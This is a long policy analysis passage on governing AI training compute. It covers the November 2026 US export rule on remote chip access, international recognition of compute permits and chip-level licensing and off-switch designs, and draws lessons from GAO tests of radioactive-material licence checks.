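Data centers that already served restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application that BIS is still considering on that date won't allow them to continue. A provider without a licence would have to cut such customers off or reduce them to fewer than 760 chips, possibly in the middle of a training run.

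This provision applies to data centers that supply a "significant volume" of compute, which the rule doesn't define. WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold. The penalty is also vague. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. The threat of restrictions gives operators good reason to comply if they plan to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less reason if they already have all the chips they want, unless BIS can also punish them for the change of use.

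The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers software that a company designs and uses only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to choose what its visitors see, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

This exemption requires the provider to know what the customer is doing with the chips, which a speed threshold otherwise makes unnecessary. Recommender systems also need training, and a provider can't tell from a power reading whether the text on its servers is advertising or training data for a chatbot. The word "exclusively" helps a little, because even one chatbot on the rented chips ends the exemption. But the provider would first have to find the chatbot, and the surest way is to look at the customer's software.

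### How the licence differs from a compute permit

| | November 2026 rule | Compute permit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The chip supplier or data-center operator | The developer |
| Trigger | The customer's headquarters, above 12 million TPP | The size of the training run |
| Subject of the decision | A supply of chips or compute | One planned run |
| What the provider checks | Who owns the customer, and whom it serves | Whether the permit is valid and covers the order |

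For example, a data center in Norway needs a licence to rent 800 H100-class chips to a Chinese carmaker for a hundred days, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new rule requires no licence if it rents 50,000 of these chips to a French developer that trains one model with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about sixty times as much compute. Nor does anyone have to report that training run to the US government.

BIS's justification for the rule could apply to either customer. The preamble warns of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, and a stolen French model might help with all three. BIS is worried about who controls the model, so it licenses the relationship with the customer. That makes sense for an export office, which exists to keep technology from particular countries and has no obvious expertise in judging a training plan.

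The operator applies for the licence itself and receives it from BIS, so it never has to judge whether a customer's licence is genuine. Customers could still forge their ownership papers. A restricted company can also set up a firm in Dubai with a local director, and the operator has to find the parent behind it. A permit scheme would face these ownership risks as well as the risk of forged permits.

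Much of the rule could be reused in a permit scheme if Congress wanted one. A provider could need a licence whenever it allocates chips to a training run that is above the threshold and has no compute permit. The change-of-use rule would stop the provider from importing the chips for another purpose and then switching them to such a run. The licence requirement would no longer depend on where the customer is headquartered. The rule has not been in force long enough to show whether operators abroad will obey it.

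### How American law reaches a data center in Malaysia

States mostly regulate what happens on their own territory, and the 2024 cloud proposal kept to that practice by leaving out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. The November rule applies much more widely because it covers the chips themselves, and American export law applies to certain goods wherever they are. A Malaysian company that has never dealt with an American can therefore break the rule by renting out an Nvidia chip. WilmerHale adds that the new end-use control makes no exception for data centers run by American companies, so it can cover a training run at an overseas subsidiary if the customer is from a listed country.

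BIS also controls many chips made outside the United States, such as those Nvidia has manufactured in Taiwan, where most of its chips are made. Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS can control a good that is the product of certain American software or technology, or that comes from a factory using American equipment. The November rule keeps the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips. Foreign-made servers containing American chips can also be covered. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts ordinarily falls outside the rules, but that allowance doesn't apply here when the supplier knows of a restricted use.

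BIS has little power to raid a data center in Malaysia, so the rule's force abroad comes mostly from the threat to cut off the center's supply of chips. BIS has also warned countries that tolerating evasion may lead to import restrictions, licence requirements for their chip purchases, a lower rank in the American export-control system, and the placement of their companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a special licence to buy American goods.

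The rule has several limits, one of which is inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If a data center in Virginia rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese company, the chips neither leave the country nor change use abroad, so the section appears not to apply. The unfinished 2024 cloud rule would have required a report on a large training run. Other restrictions, such as sanctions on named companies, still apply in Virginia. Even so, some Chinese customers may now find it easier to rent in the United States than in Malaysia.

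BIS may claim authority over a chip that a Chinese factory made with American machines, but in practice it cannot make a data center in Shenzhen comply. The US government has instead tried to use chip sales as leverage. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell certain chips to China case by case. One condition, according to the Federal Register, is that the buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorized remote access. The Chinese buyer therefore has to enforce the rule itself, and American officials depend largely on its word that it does.

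China has legal means to respond. In 2021 its Commerce Ministry issued rules against foreign laws that interfere with Chinese companies' business in third countries, which would include renting from a data center in Malaysia. The ministry can order people not to comply with such a law, and a Chinese company that loses business can sue those who do. A cloud company with offices in both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai could then be penalized by the US if it kept a Chinese customer and sued in China if it dropped that customer. China can also apply its own export controls to foreign-made goods. In October 2025 it announced controls on those containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the next month during a truce with Washington.

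In the long run, the more damaging reply may be for China to build its own chips, as Egan and Heim feared in 2023. If a Malaysian data center could buy good Chinese chips made without American technology, it could serve any customer without asking BIS. A permit scheme that relied on American control of chips would then no longer cover that data center.

### Five countries under closer control

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to forbidden users higher than normal there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need the licence if their supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

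Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies. The Emirates are not among the five countries, and the paper probably includes them because of a separate part of the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, and the Emirates belong to one of those groups.

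BIS will weigh how well each country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS, which gives a government that wants chips for its industry a reason to improve its supervision. Malaysia was already moving that way. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said days before the rule came out that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An inspector needs both figures to check whether a company has accounted for all its computing, and few other governments collect them.

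The exemption also gives American-owned buyers an advantage, because a Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence that its American-owned competitor in Singapore doesn't need. BIS can defend this by arguing that it can inspect and punish an American parent more easily. Governments in the region may see the exemption as a trade barrier, which would give them less reason to help with enforcement.

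### Whether the statute permits the rule

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company does not ship the machine to its customer, who sends in work and gets back results.

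BIS now relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control goods, software and technology. Its best defence is probably that the rule still controls a good, because the operator needs a licence to put the chip to a new use, and BIS has long required licences for particular uses of exported goods. WilmerHale reads the rule as regulating foreign companies' computing services and doubts that this defence covers the whole rule. The doubt is smallest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center it knows serves Chinese customers. It is greater when an operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago signs a new customer, because only the service has changed.

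The doubt is greater because BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the agency's powers to foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The bill would have been less necessary if the 2018 act already covered such use. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. The bill has support in both parties, but industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad power over an international service.

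According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, supports the bill but calls its definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The bill had not become law when the rule came out, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the Senate hasn't passed it by then.

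Courts may take a while to settle whether the rule is valid. American export law exempts most of BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging regulations, so a clear test may come only when BIS tries to punish an operator. Until then, a cautious company will comply, because defying the rule would risk its supply of chips.

Even the Remote Access Security Act would not provide a legal basis for compute permits in general. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the Act as a power over remote access by foreign persons. The Delaware developer with 50,000 chips in an American data center is not a foreign person, so Congress would have to pass a separate law to require it to show a permit.

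### Recognizing another state's permits

Only BIS's approval counts under the November rule. If Malaysia examined a Chinese customer thoroughly and approved the rental, the operator would still need an American licence. If several states issued compute permits and each accepted only its own, a developer might need one from its own government, one from the state where the data center is located and one from the United States because of the chips. Mutual recognition would let the developer use one permit for all three.

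Suppose a French developer has a French permit for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to train partly in Texas and partly in Japan. The American and Japanese providers first need a way to read the permit and trust its signature, which is the easy part. Border officers already check the electronic chips in foreign passports with public keys that governments share through the UN's civil aviation agency, and permit offices could exchange keys and revocation lists in the same way.

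The three governments would also have to agree on where to record the allowance, because the developer could use it twice if the United States and Japan kept separate registers. A single balance would prevent this, and the most natural place for it is the register of the state that issued the permit, here France. Foreign providers would then report their customer's orders to France, and some governments might not like that.

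They would also need a common definition of a training run. If permits followed the thresholds now in EU and American state law, a French developer training with 5 × 10^25 operations would need a permit in France but not in Texas. Unless the Texan provider applied French law to its French customer, the developer could avoid its own government's requirement by renting abroad. They would also have to count fine-tuning in the same way.

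A state must also decide which developers are its own. It could use the November rule's test, the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, which gives one answer even for a company with subsidiaries in ten countries. But a company can move its headquarters, and developers may move to a country whose permit office is known to be lenient, so governments can't recognize each other's permits on the basis of signatures alone. Each government has to believe that the others' officials actually review the plans, and would probably insist on inspecting their work and keeping the right to refuse a run in its territory.

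The rescinded Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. Hogan Lovells lists 18 places, including the United States, that had easier access to chips. For some shipments, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on, or rent them out over the internet, to anyone outside this group. Above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100-class chips, BIS had to receive the promise before the first export.

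Most other countries would have been limited to 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100-class chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). At 40% utilization, that is enough for one run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. A government that committed to protecting the chips could have had its limit raised by up to 100%, but BIS alone would have judged whether it had kept that commitment. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

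The bargaining continued in private. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed many of the same customer checks and security conditions country by country, for instance when it approved chips for certain Middle Eastern states. Governments can reach such deals faster than a treaty. But the terms differ from deal to deal, so a provider with data centers in five countries may have to follow five sets of conditions, and a permit office in one country can't require anything of the others.

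Two proposals would replace this patchwork with an international body. In 2023, Robert Trager and others suggested that it should certify states rather than companies. Inspectors would check whether a country's regulation met agreed standards, as they do for aviation authorities, and certified states could refuse to export AI chips to the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency check national systems and that a treaty bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Under either plan, a provider would need only a list of certified states, and could accept a permit from any of them and turn away developers from everywhere else.

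Both plans use access to chips to make states join, so they depend on agreement among the few countries that make the best chips. China is the hardest case because it wouldn't accept a certificate from a body it considered American, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese permit for the use of an American data center.

A narrower agreement might still be possible. Each state could promise that its providers will not supply a foreign developer above the threshold unless the developer has a permit from its own government. An American provider would ask a Chinese developer for a Chinese permit as well as whatever BIS requires, and a Chinese provider would ask an American developer for an American permit. Neither government would have to trust the other's reviewers, because the foreign permit would not replace its own decision. The foreign permit would only keep developers from avoiding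 their own regulator by renting from the other country's providers.

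## Licences checked by the chip instead of the provider

A government permit works only if whoever holds the chips checks it. Some engineers want to build the check into the chip itself, which would stop or slow down unless its owner kept supplying signed authorizations. They call this offline licensing. The licence is a small file that the chip reads, and it is separate from the export licences that BIS issues.

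### How a chip's budget runs down

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version simple enough for chips already on the market. It changes only the firmware, the low-level code that operates a chip's hardware, and works like this:

1. The regulator signs a file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants an allowance, for example 10^15 clock cycles.
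2. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for such a file and checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which has to be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. If everything matches, the firmware records the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for the next licence. If there isn't one, it does no computing until the owner provides it.

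A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. An H100 ticks roughly 1.8 billion times a second, so 10^15 cycles would last about six days. Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can already count them, and because he only wants to switch chips on or off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other things to count, such as arithmetic operations, electricity or data moved to and from memory, and would also let a chip without a licence continue at reduced speed. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock certain functions of a chip, through its On Demand service.

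*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can bring the licence in on a physical drive. The designs use a budget instead of an "off" signal, which an owner could block by unplugging a cable. When the budget runs out, the chip stops unless it has received new permission.

The serial number prevents an owner from using a licence twice, and the chip's identity prevents the owner from copying the licence to other chips. Saving licences up is harder to prevent. An owner with a year's supply could ignore a ban for a year, so Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators could demand signed proof from the chips that they have used their old ones.

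### Licences for 29,000 chips

In the hundred-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100-class chips, at 40% utilization, each chip has to do:

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A 30-day licence with a matching compute budget would allow each chip about 10^21 FLOP, and the whole cluster 3 × 10^25. Each chip would need a licence at the start of the run and renewals on days 30, 60 and 90, the last for only ten days' work. That makes four licences per chip and 116,000 for the run. A computer could sign them all within minutes, so the regulator's main task would be deciding whether to renew.

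At 50% utilization, each licence would run out after 24 days, but the run would finish in 80 days, so it would still need four licences. A budget in clock cycles instead lasts 30 days at any utilization, so a more efficient developer gets more training out of each licence.

The length of a licence also determines how fast the regulator can stop a run. If it withdrew approval on day 31, the chips would already have their second licence and could do almost 3 × 10^25 more FLOP before day 60. A provider that checks a revocation list daily could shut the run down the next day. Weekly licences would limit the extra computing to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer would need 14 renewals instead of three.

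Current chips may not have enough memory for frequent licence renewals. The firmware has to record each used licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. At one bit per licence, five years of monthly renewals would take 60 bits, and five years of weekly renewals would take 260.

### Approving a run instead of a chip

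A budget of 10^21 FLOP per chip doesn't restrict what the chip is used for, so a developer with 100,000 licensed chips could use any of them for a run nobody had reviewed. Licensing a specific run requires hardware that can identify which computations belong to that run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that could check licences itself. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through. The paper describes several kinds of "operating licence" for such hardware. One would be required for any use of the chip, which makes it a remote off switch. Another would be required only for large training runs, and a developer could get it by passing an audit. The hardware could also require an authority's signature for one specific run, which is the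 closest any of these designs comes to a compute permit.

Run approval might work as follows when combined with the paper's method for counting FLOP. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results its chip sends out, stating how many operations went into them. The next processor adds its own chip's work to the total, so the count travels with the partly trained model. Before a step that would take the total past the threshold, the processor checks for a signature covering this run and blocks the step if there isn't one. The processors also need fairly detailed records of where each result came from to avoid counting the same work twice.

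This would deal with splitting better than a register of orders, because the receipts for a run split among four providers would add up to its full size without any reporting by the providers. But it only works if the model's parameters stay encrypted when they leave a chip. Otherwise, a developer could export them and continue the training on ordinary chips. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system, since the hardware could not easily detect that they belonged together. According to the paper, such a system would probably perform worse than a single large model. The paper suggests that regulators look for developers with many similar runs at the same time.

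A run can also require signatures from several authorities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests this for starting a frontier run, and the flexHEG paper would let governments choose whether to require a signature from any one of a group, a majority or all of them. If France, Japan and the United States each had a key and one signature were enough, developers would apply to whichever office was most lenient. If all three were necessary, any government could block a competitor's run. Requiring two of the three would make both harder, and a thief would have to steal two keys. A government might also want proof that the others hadn't secretly approved something, but the flexHEG paper considers it harder to show that a licence doesn't exist than to show that one does.

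### Compared with a check at the provider

Checking licences on the chip has a clear advantage where the developer owns the data center, as SpaceX does. If SpaceX's chips had the feature, they would run out of allowance like anyone else's.

Permit checks by providers are easier to apply to chips already sold. A law could require providers to check permits from the day it took effect, even for ten-year-old hardware, whereas an old chip would need new firmware signed by the manufacturer and installed by the owner. Petrie would make the update a condition of the warranty, or of easy approval for future purchases from the United States. That might persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but would do little to persuade a smuggler. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also acknowledges that some concentrations of chips without the feature will always remain, and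 that a state able to make chips could go back to making them without it.

A stolen or destroyed signing key does more harm when chips check licences than when providers do. A provider can still catch a forged token by checking the register, but a chip working offline has no register and would accept every licence the thief signed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) also considers what would happen if every copy of the key were destroyed. All the chips that depended on it would stop permanently, because the design wires the public key into the circuit to prevent tampering, so it can't be replaced. An authority that signs tokens for providers could publish a new key the same week.

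The proposed protections are backup copies of the keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several parties. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. If three keys are all required, losing one makes signing impossible.

A provider can also avoid shutting down lawful work more easily than a chip can. If a developer's renewal is delayed, the provider can phone the authority or leave the chips on for another day. A chip stops when its meter reaches zero, even if the regulator was late, the network was down, or a faulty licence circuit rejected a genuine signature. In the 2024 design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off, so a power cut would use up licences. If one renewal in a thousand failed, 29 of the 29,000 chips would stop, and since all the chips in a large run work in step,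 the run might stall until the operator replaced them. At $700,000 for an idle day, even short failures would be expensive.

Most problems with delivering licences are manageable. Petrie would let chips store more than one licence and make each last long enough to arrange another way of delivering new ones. But a developer with two months of licences stored can keep training for two months after its approval is withdrawn.

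### How close the technology is

In 2024 Petrie thought that chip makers could have firmware licensing ready within a year, because Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security functions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, firmware licences on current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the most common attack. The attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment the chip checks the manufacturer's signature, which can make the check pass. Doing this reliably on thousands of chips is harder than doing it once in a laboratory.

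The 2025 off-switch design is meant to defeat such attacks by putting thousands of tiny circuits on each chip. Each circuit checks licences by itself and controls some small but essential function, such as routing data, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so it needs no permanent record of old licences. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. In one calculation, he assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences a day for each circuit. At that rate, the 29,000 chips would need 58 million signatures a day, or about 670 a second, which ordinary equipment could handle.

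This design exists only on paper. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the equipped chips would replace the older ones in frontier work at some point between late 2030 and the end of 2034. The designers had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centers now under construction.

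Adding separate devices to existing servers would be faster. The most promising candidate is the network card, which connects a chip to other servers, because a replacement card could count and block traffic. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than a built-in one. Baker and colleagues still see advantages in separate devices, because designers can make them secure without redesigning or delaying the AI chip. As a reason for caution about built-in security, they cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020.

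### Location tracking and the Chip Security Act

Congress has been debating a different feature, location tracking, which reveals where a chip is without stopping it from working. A licensed chip needs permission to run, wherever it is. To track a chip, a server at a known place sends it a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s, so tracking is much closer to use than licensing. Tracking overlaps with licensing only if the chip stops whenever it can't confirm its location, because whoever runs the server could then disable the chip by not answering it.

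The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to curb chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a press release in which the bill's supporters say the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the bill does not require manufacturers to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown and lets existing business practices count as security mechanisms. Both accounts could be right if the department is allowed to accept a company's own records as verification.

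By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On December 3 Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Even if the bill passed, it would not require chips to have a licence to run. The provision closest to such a requirement directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

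### Objections to an off switch

Licensing hardware takes chip makers time to design and adds nothing that most customers want. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed found it "very difficult" to win over hardware companies, because security competes with performance and fixing a flaw can delay a product. Nvidia also objects on principle. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches because hackers would find and exploit them.

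The chip holds only the public key, so it contains no secret to steal. The regulator's private key could still be stolen, though, and it would be among the most valuable secrets in the world if it controlled millions of chips.

Nvidia also worries about sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies need to compete in China, and Chinese buyers are unlikely to want a chip that Washington can turn off. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Petrie thinks licensing could help sales, because the US government might allow exports it now forbids if it could later disable the chips. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* predicts that governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relaxed export controls.

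People who fear political abuse object to anyone having the power to stop chips. Some proposals would create that power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" for dangerous training runs. The flexHEG paper acknowledges that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse" and proposes protections. Several states would have to approve any rule, and outsiders could inspect the whole design. Another option is to use the hardware only to verify what developers report, with no ability to block anything.

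The paper's most useful protection for ordinary users is a "baseline ruleset", which lists what a chip may always do, even without a licence. It could allow any work on a small cluster, or running models that an authority has signed as safe. A regulator that refused to renew a licence could then stop a company from training a frontier model but not from serving its customers with an approved one. But users can't easily be forced to update the list. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous model within the baseline rules, the authorities might be unable to block it on chips already sold.

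## Radioactive materials: government tests with false licences

American sellers of radioactive material have had to check their buyers' licences for decades, whereas no cloud company has ever had to ask a customer for a compute permit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the licence checks in 2007, 2016 and 2022. Its investigators posed as fake companies and found willing sellers each time.

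### Who issues the licences and who checks them

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and pipeline inspectors use them to find flaws in welds. A source is a piece of radioactive material, usually in a sealed capsule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences to own one in 11 states. The other 39, called agreement states, issue their own under rules that must be compatible with the NRC's. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), there were about 21,000 licences for the larger sources, and the NRC handled about 2,900 of them.

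Regulators rank amounts of radioactive material on a scale from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Amounts in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to injure anyone permanently. Officials mainly fear a "dirty bomb", in which ordinary explosives scatter the material. The radiation would probably kill few people, but cleaning up and keeping people out of the area could cost billions.

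A seller of a category 1 or 2 amount must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator. It can contact the office that issued the licence or use the NRC's online License Verification System, which opened in 2013. The system confirms that the licence is valid and covers the order, and that the buyer's recorded stock is within its limit. The stock figures come from a national register, to which owners report every sale, shipment and disposal by the end of the next business day. Provider A followed nearly the same procedure with its token and the central register. In an emergency, if the seller can't reach the regulator and the system is down, it may accept the buyer's written statement, but must confirm it by the end of the next business day.

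For sources in category 3 and below, rules from 1978 let the seller choose among several ways to check the buyer's licence. The seller can ask the regulator, but many just obtain a copy of the licence. The national register leaves these smaller sources out. NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* explains that security requirements rise with the danger of the source. That is a sensible way to use inspectors' time, but a large category 3 source is only slightly smaller than a small category 2 source, so two of them can add up to category 2.

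### Three tests

| Report | Applications for a licence | Response of the sellers | What the orders added up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two: one approved, one withdrawn | Two agreed to supply | Category 3, from smaller amounts |
| 2016 | Three: one approved, two unsuccessful | Two agreed to supply | Category 2, from two category 3 sources |
| 2022 | None: the investigators used false licences | Two delivered, one foreign seller checked with the regulator | Two category 3 amounts, which could have reached category 2 |

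In *Nuclear Security*, their testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) described the first test, in which investigators applied for licences for two invented companies. The NRC approved one application in four weeks without a visit. The agreement state that received the other planned a visit, and the investigators withdrew the application because they had no office to show. They then used an altered copy of the NRC's licence to ask two suppliers for more radioactive material than the original allowed. Both agreed, and one offered a volume discount. A representative of one supplier said that his company didn't check licences with the NRC.

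The NRC suspended this kind of licensing until it had new guidance. NRC (2007) also played down the danger, saying that a dirty bomb made from these devices would give off as much radiation as a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. But it promised that new applicants for such licences would get a visit or have to appear in person.

GAO tested those visits for a 2016 report. Investigators rented empty premises for three invented companies and did nothing to make them look like businesses, to see whether an inspector would notice. Two of the three regulators noticed. One asked for business documents that the investigators couldn't produce and could not confirm the work history of the supposed safety officer. The other wanted to see the storage and safety measures in place before issuing a licence. The third regulator's official accepted promises that all this would follow and handed over the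 licence at the end of the visit.

The NRC's reviews of the state offices would not have predicted which one would give out the licence. That office had satisfactory ratings in every area and used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two. One of the offices that refused had recently been under closer NRC supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. If governments come to recognize each other's compute permits, they will want to inspect one another's permit offices, and this case suggests that a review of procedures may not find the weak one. Occasionally submitting a false application would be a better test.

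One seller accepted that licence and signed a commitment to supply a source just below the category 2 threshold. A second seller then accepted an altered copy of the licence and agreed to supply another source. Together the two sources came to a category 2 amount. GAO had no contact with the regulator about this larger amount, because each seller saw only a category 3 order.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the third test, in which investigators sent false licences to two American sellers without applying for real ones. They paid for category 3 amounts of radioactive material and refused the packages on arrival, so the material went back to the sellers. This was the first of the tests in which sellers shipped material rather than only promising to sell it.

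The investigators had also tried to buy abroad to test the checks at the border. One foreign seller contacted the agreement state named on the licence, though no American rule required it to. The state recognized the licence as false and called the FBI. The seller lost the sale, and the investigators gave up.

In the three tests, five sellers accepted a false or altered licence without finding out, and the only seller known to have asked the regulator learned the truth at once. The numbers are very small. In 2016, GAO chose the states partly because they issued many licences of the type it wanted, and it warned that the results don't generalize. The tests show that such purchases are possible, but not how often a criminal would succeed. GAO also never tried to buy a category 1 or 2 amount, because the seller would have had to verify the licence. The tests therefore didn't cover this stricter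 check. The investigators' decision to avoid it is some evidence that it deters people, but not that it would catch every attempt.

### An argument about a phone call

GAO has asked for much the same changes since 2016. It wants sellers to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator, and the NRC to add category 3 sources to the national register and all the licences to its central database. The NRC's staff proposed tracking category 3 sources in 2009, partly because buyers could accumulate them, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two.

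After the 2016 test, the NRC wrote to the agreement states about the importance of checks before licensing and gave their officials more training. In 2017 its staff advised against most of GAO's recommendations because they judged that the risk of an incident with category 3 sources did not justify the cost. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) puts the most expensive version of the tracking plan at about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, shared among the NRC, the states and industry.

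GAO's answer is that the NRC estimated the costs but not the benefits. Studies by Sandia National Laboratories estimated the damage from a single dirty bomb at $24 to $30 billion, even with a category 3 amount in some cases. By GAO's reckoning the tracking plan would cost about $27 million over ten years. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even point:

$27 million ÷ $24 billion ≈ 0.0011

The plan would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack during the decade by about a tenth of a percentage point. GAO doesn't estimate how much tracking would lower that chance, so its comparison doesn't show whether the plan would pay for itself. A very determined group might steal a source instead, as a technician in Arizona did in 2019, taking three from his workplace.

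A disagreement about what counts as harm underlies the argument about cost. When the NRC sets security rules, it considers deaths and injuries from radiation, and an explosion that scatters a category 3 amount causes few of these. Other agencies also consider economic damage. In 2019, contractors accidentally released less than a category 3 amount of cesium at a University of Washington building in Seattle, and the cleanup and other costs came to $156 million. The NRC has declined to count such losses, saying that doing so would significantly change its basic assumptions about safety and security.

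A permit office for compute would face the same choice. It might see little reason to check medium-sized runs if it counted only deaths it could trace to a model, but it might want to check many more if it also counted economic damage from cyberattacks. If the legislature doesn't specify which harms count, the office will probably choose whichever answer suits its habits and budget.

The commissioners overruled their staff in December 2021 and asked for a rule that would make sellers verify category 3 licences. A year later the staff had a draft. By then GAO had published the results of its third test, and the NRC agreed that the problem needed timely action. Officials said they could have ordered sellers to phone the regulator before a rule was in place, but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. In March 2024 the commissioners voted two to two on the draft, with the fifth seat empty, so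 it was not approved. GAO then advised Congress to require the checks by law.

Nothing had changed by March 2026, according to GAO's page on its recommendations. The NRC was still working on a smaller improvement, adding QR codes and other digital features to make licences harder to fake. It had delayed that work to modernize its verification system first, and expected to finish in the first quarter of 2027. So ten years after GAO first recommended the phone call, a seller may still accept a copy of a licence for a category 3 source.

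### What carries over to compute permits

The tests support a rule that providers should confirm a permit with its issuer instead of judging the document themselves. Sellers know their products but are not experts in false paperwork, and they have a reason not to look closely, since they could lose the sale. The foreign seller lost its order by asking, and a cloud company that doubted a permit for a 10^26 FLOP training run would put about $70 million of business at risk.

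A digital signature would have stopped most of these false licences, but a provider would still have to ask the authority whether it had revoked the permit or the developer had used it up. The query also leaves a record with the authority, so an inspector can see which providers checked and when. A seller that only has a false licence in its files can claim that it was deceived.

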